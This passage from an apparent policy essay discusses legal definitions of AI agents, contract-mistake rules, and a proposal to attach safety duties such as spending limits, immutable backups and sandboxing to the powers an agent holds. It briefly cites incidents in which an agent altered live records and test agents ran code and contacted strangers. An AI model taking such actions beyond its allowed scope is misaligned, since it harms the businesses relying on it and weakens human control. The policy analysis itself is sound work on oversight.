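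Under the Act, this right covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. The official comment adds that errors by the software itself fall under other rules, including the ordinary law of mistake. Some accounts make the right sound wider, such as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), which says it lets customers reverse transactions if the agent provided no means to prevent or correct an error. The wholesaler cannot use this provision to cancel the 10,000 boxes, because its own agent made the mistake. A shopper whose AI assistant buys the wrong flight may have the same difficulty.

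The precedent also shows that two laws can use the same term for software but treat its mistakes differently. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-502.6. Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, part of a separate statute on computer information, also provides that electronic agents can form contracts. But it expressly allows a court to grant relief if the agents' operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like".

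The manager cannot determine from any of this which files the agent should be able to open or when a person should approve an order. The 1999 definition works because it was not written to settle these questions.

### Duties triggered by powers

A legislature could apply the same method to safety by attaching each duty to a power that someone gives an AI system. Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds people of their friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. Both might run on the same model, but only the second can spend its user's money. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* similarly argues that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review.

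The duties below are hypothetical examples of how this could work.

| Power | Possible duty | Effect on the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Enforce a limit on total spending | The ordering system holds orders above a daily total |
| Altering records | Keep a backup that the agent cannot change, and test it | The firm can restore its inventory after a mistaken deletion |
| Running code | Isolate the agent and restrict its network access | The agent does not need this power, so the firm removes it |
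| Contacting outsiders | Disclose that the sender is AI and whom it acts for | Suppliers know whom to call about a strange order |

A manager could apply this list without knowing what "agentic" means. The list would also have covered the main dangers in both incidents, because Replit's agent could alter live records and the agents in the UK test could run code and contact strangers.

However, a definition based on powers alone would cover too much. Ordinary payroll software spends money, and Schuett notes that industrial robots and vending machines can move physical objects although their risks are very different. He recommends combining several elements. A law might apply to any AI system that can spend more than $10,000 a day without a person approving each payment. This would cover the purchasing agent, which can spend up to $200,000 a day. It would not cover the fixed reordering script,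 which is not an AI system, or an agent that can buy only stamps, which would spend too little.

The threshold would have to count the combined spending of all a firm's agents. If it applied to each agent separately, a firm could run 25 agents with daily limits of $9,000 each and let them spend $225,000 a day in total. The phrase "without a person approving" is also weak, because it would exempt a system if an employee approved everything without reading it. It might be better to apply the spending limit whether or not anyone approves the payments, and set a higher limit when someone does.

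The list of powers should probably also include access to confidential information. An agent that can open the payroll files and send email can leak every salary in the firm. The duty should depend on what the agent's account can actually reach, because a law that covered only intended powers would not cover access the manager never meant to grant, such as the purchasing agent's access to the payroll files.

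Deployers would carry much of the burden because they grant the powers, and a small firm may not know what its agent's account can open. Developers could help by selling agents with these powers switched off and describing each power plainly. Such a law would not replace rules for the most advanced models, which can give dangerous advice without any of these powers. But it would deal with most of what makes the purchasing agent risky, and it would still work if developers stopped using language models.

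### Keeping the definition in guidance

Governments can also leave the definition to guidance, which is easier to revise than law. Singapore revised its framework for agents after four months, and Japan updates its guidelines every year. Correcting the missing noun in SB 1106 after it became law would have taken another bill. Guidance can explain borderline cases at length, and an organisation that reads it too broadly loses little by taking unnecessary precautions.

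The disadvantage of voluntary guidance is that nobody has to follow it, so the wholesaler could ignore even an excellent definition. Guidance can also affect legal rights without a vote, because Texas offers a defence to some companies that comply with the NIST framework or something similar. If NIST added a chapter on agents, a company might have to do more to qualify for the defence, even though the Texas legislature had changed nothing. Frequent revision has advantages, but a firm that has just rewritten its procedures may have to rewrite them again.

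A legislature could put the duty in the statute, such as enforcing a limit on total spending, and have an agency publish examples of what counts as a power to spend. An agent with a stored credit card clearly has that power. The answer is less clear for an agent that can only add items to a basket, particularly if the shop places the order automatically every Friday. The agency could add that example within weeks of hearing about it, although a court could still disagree with the agency's view.
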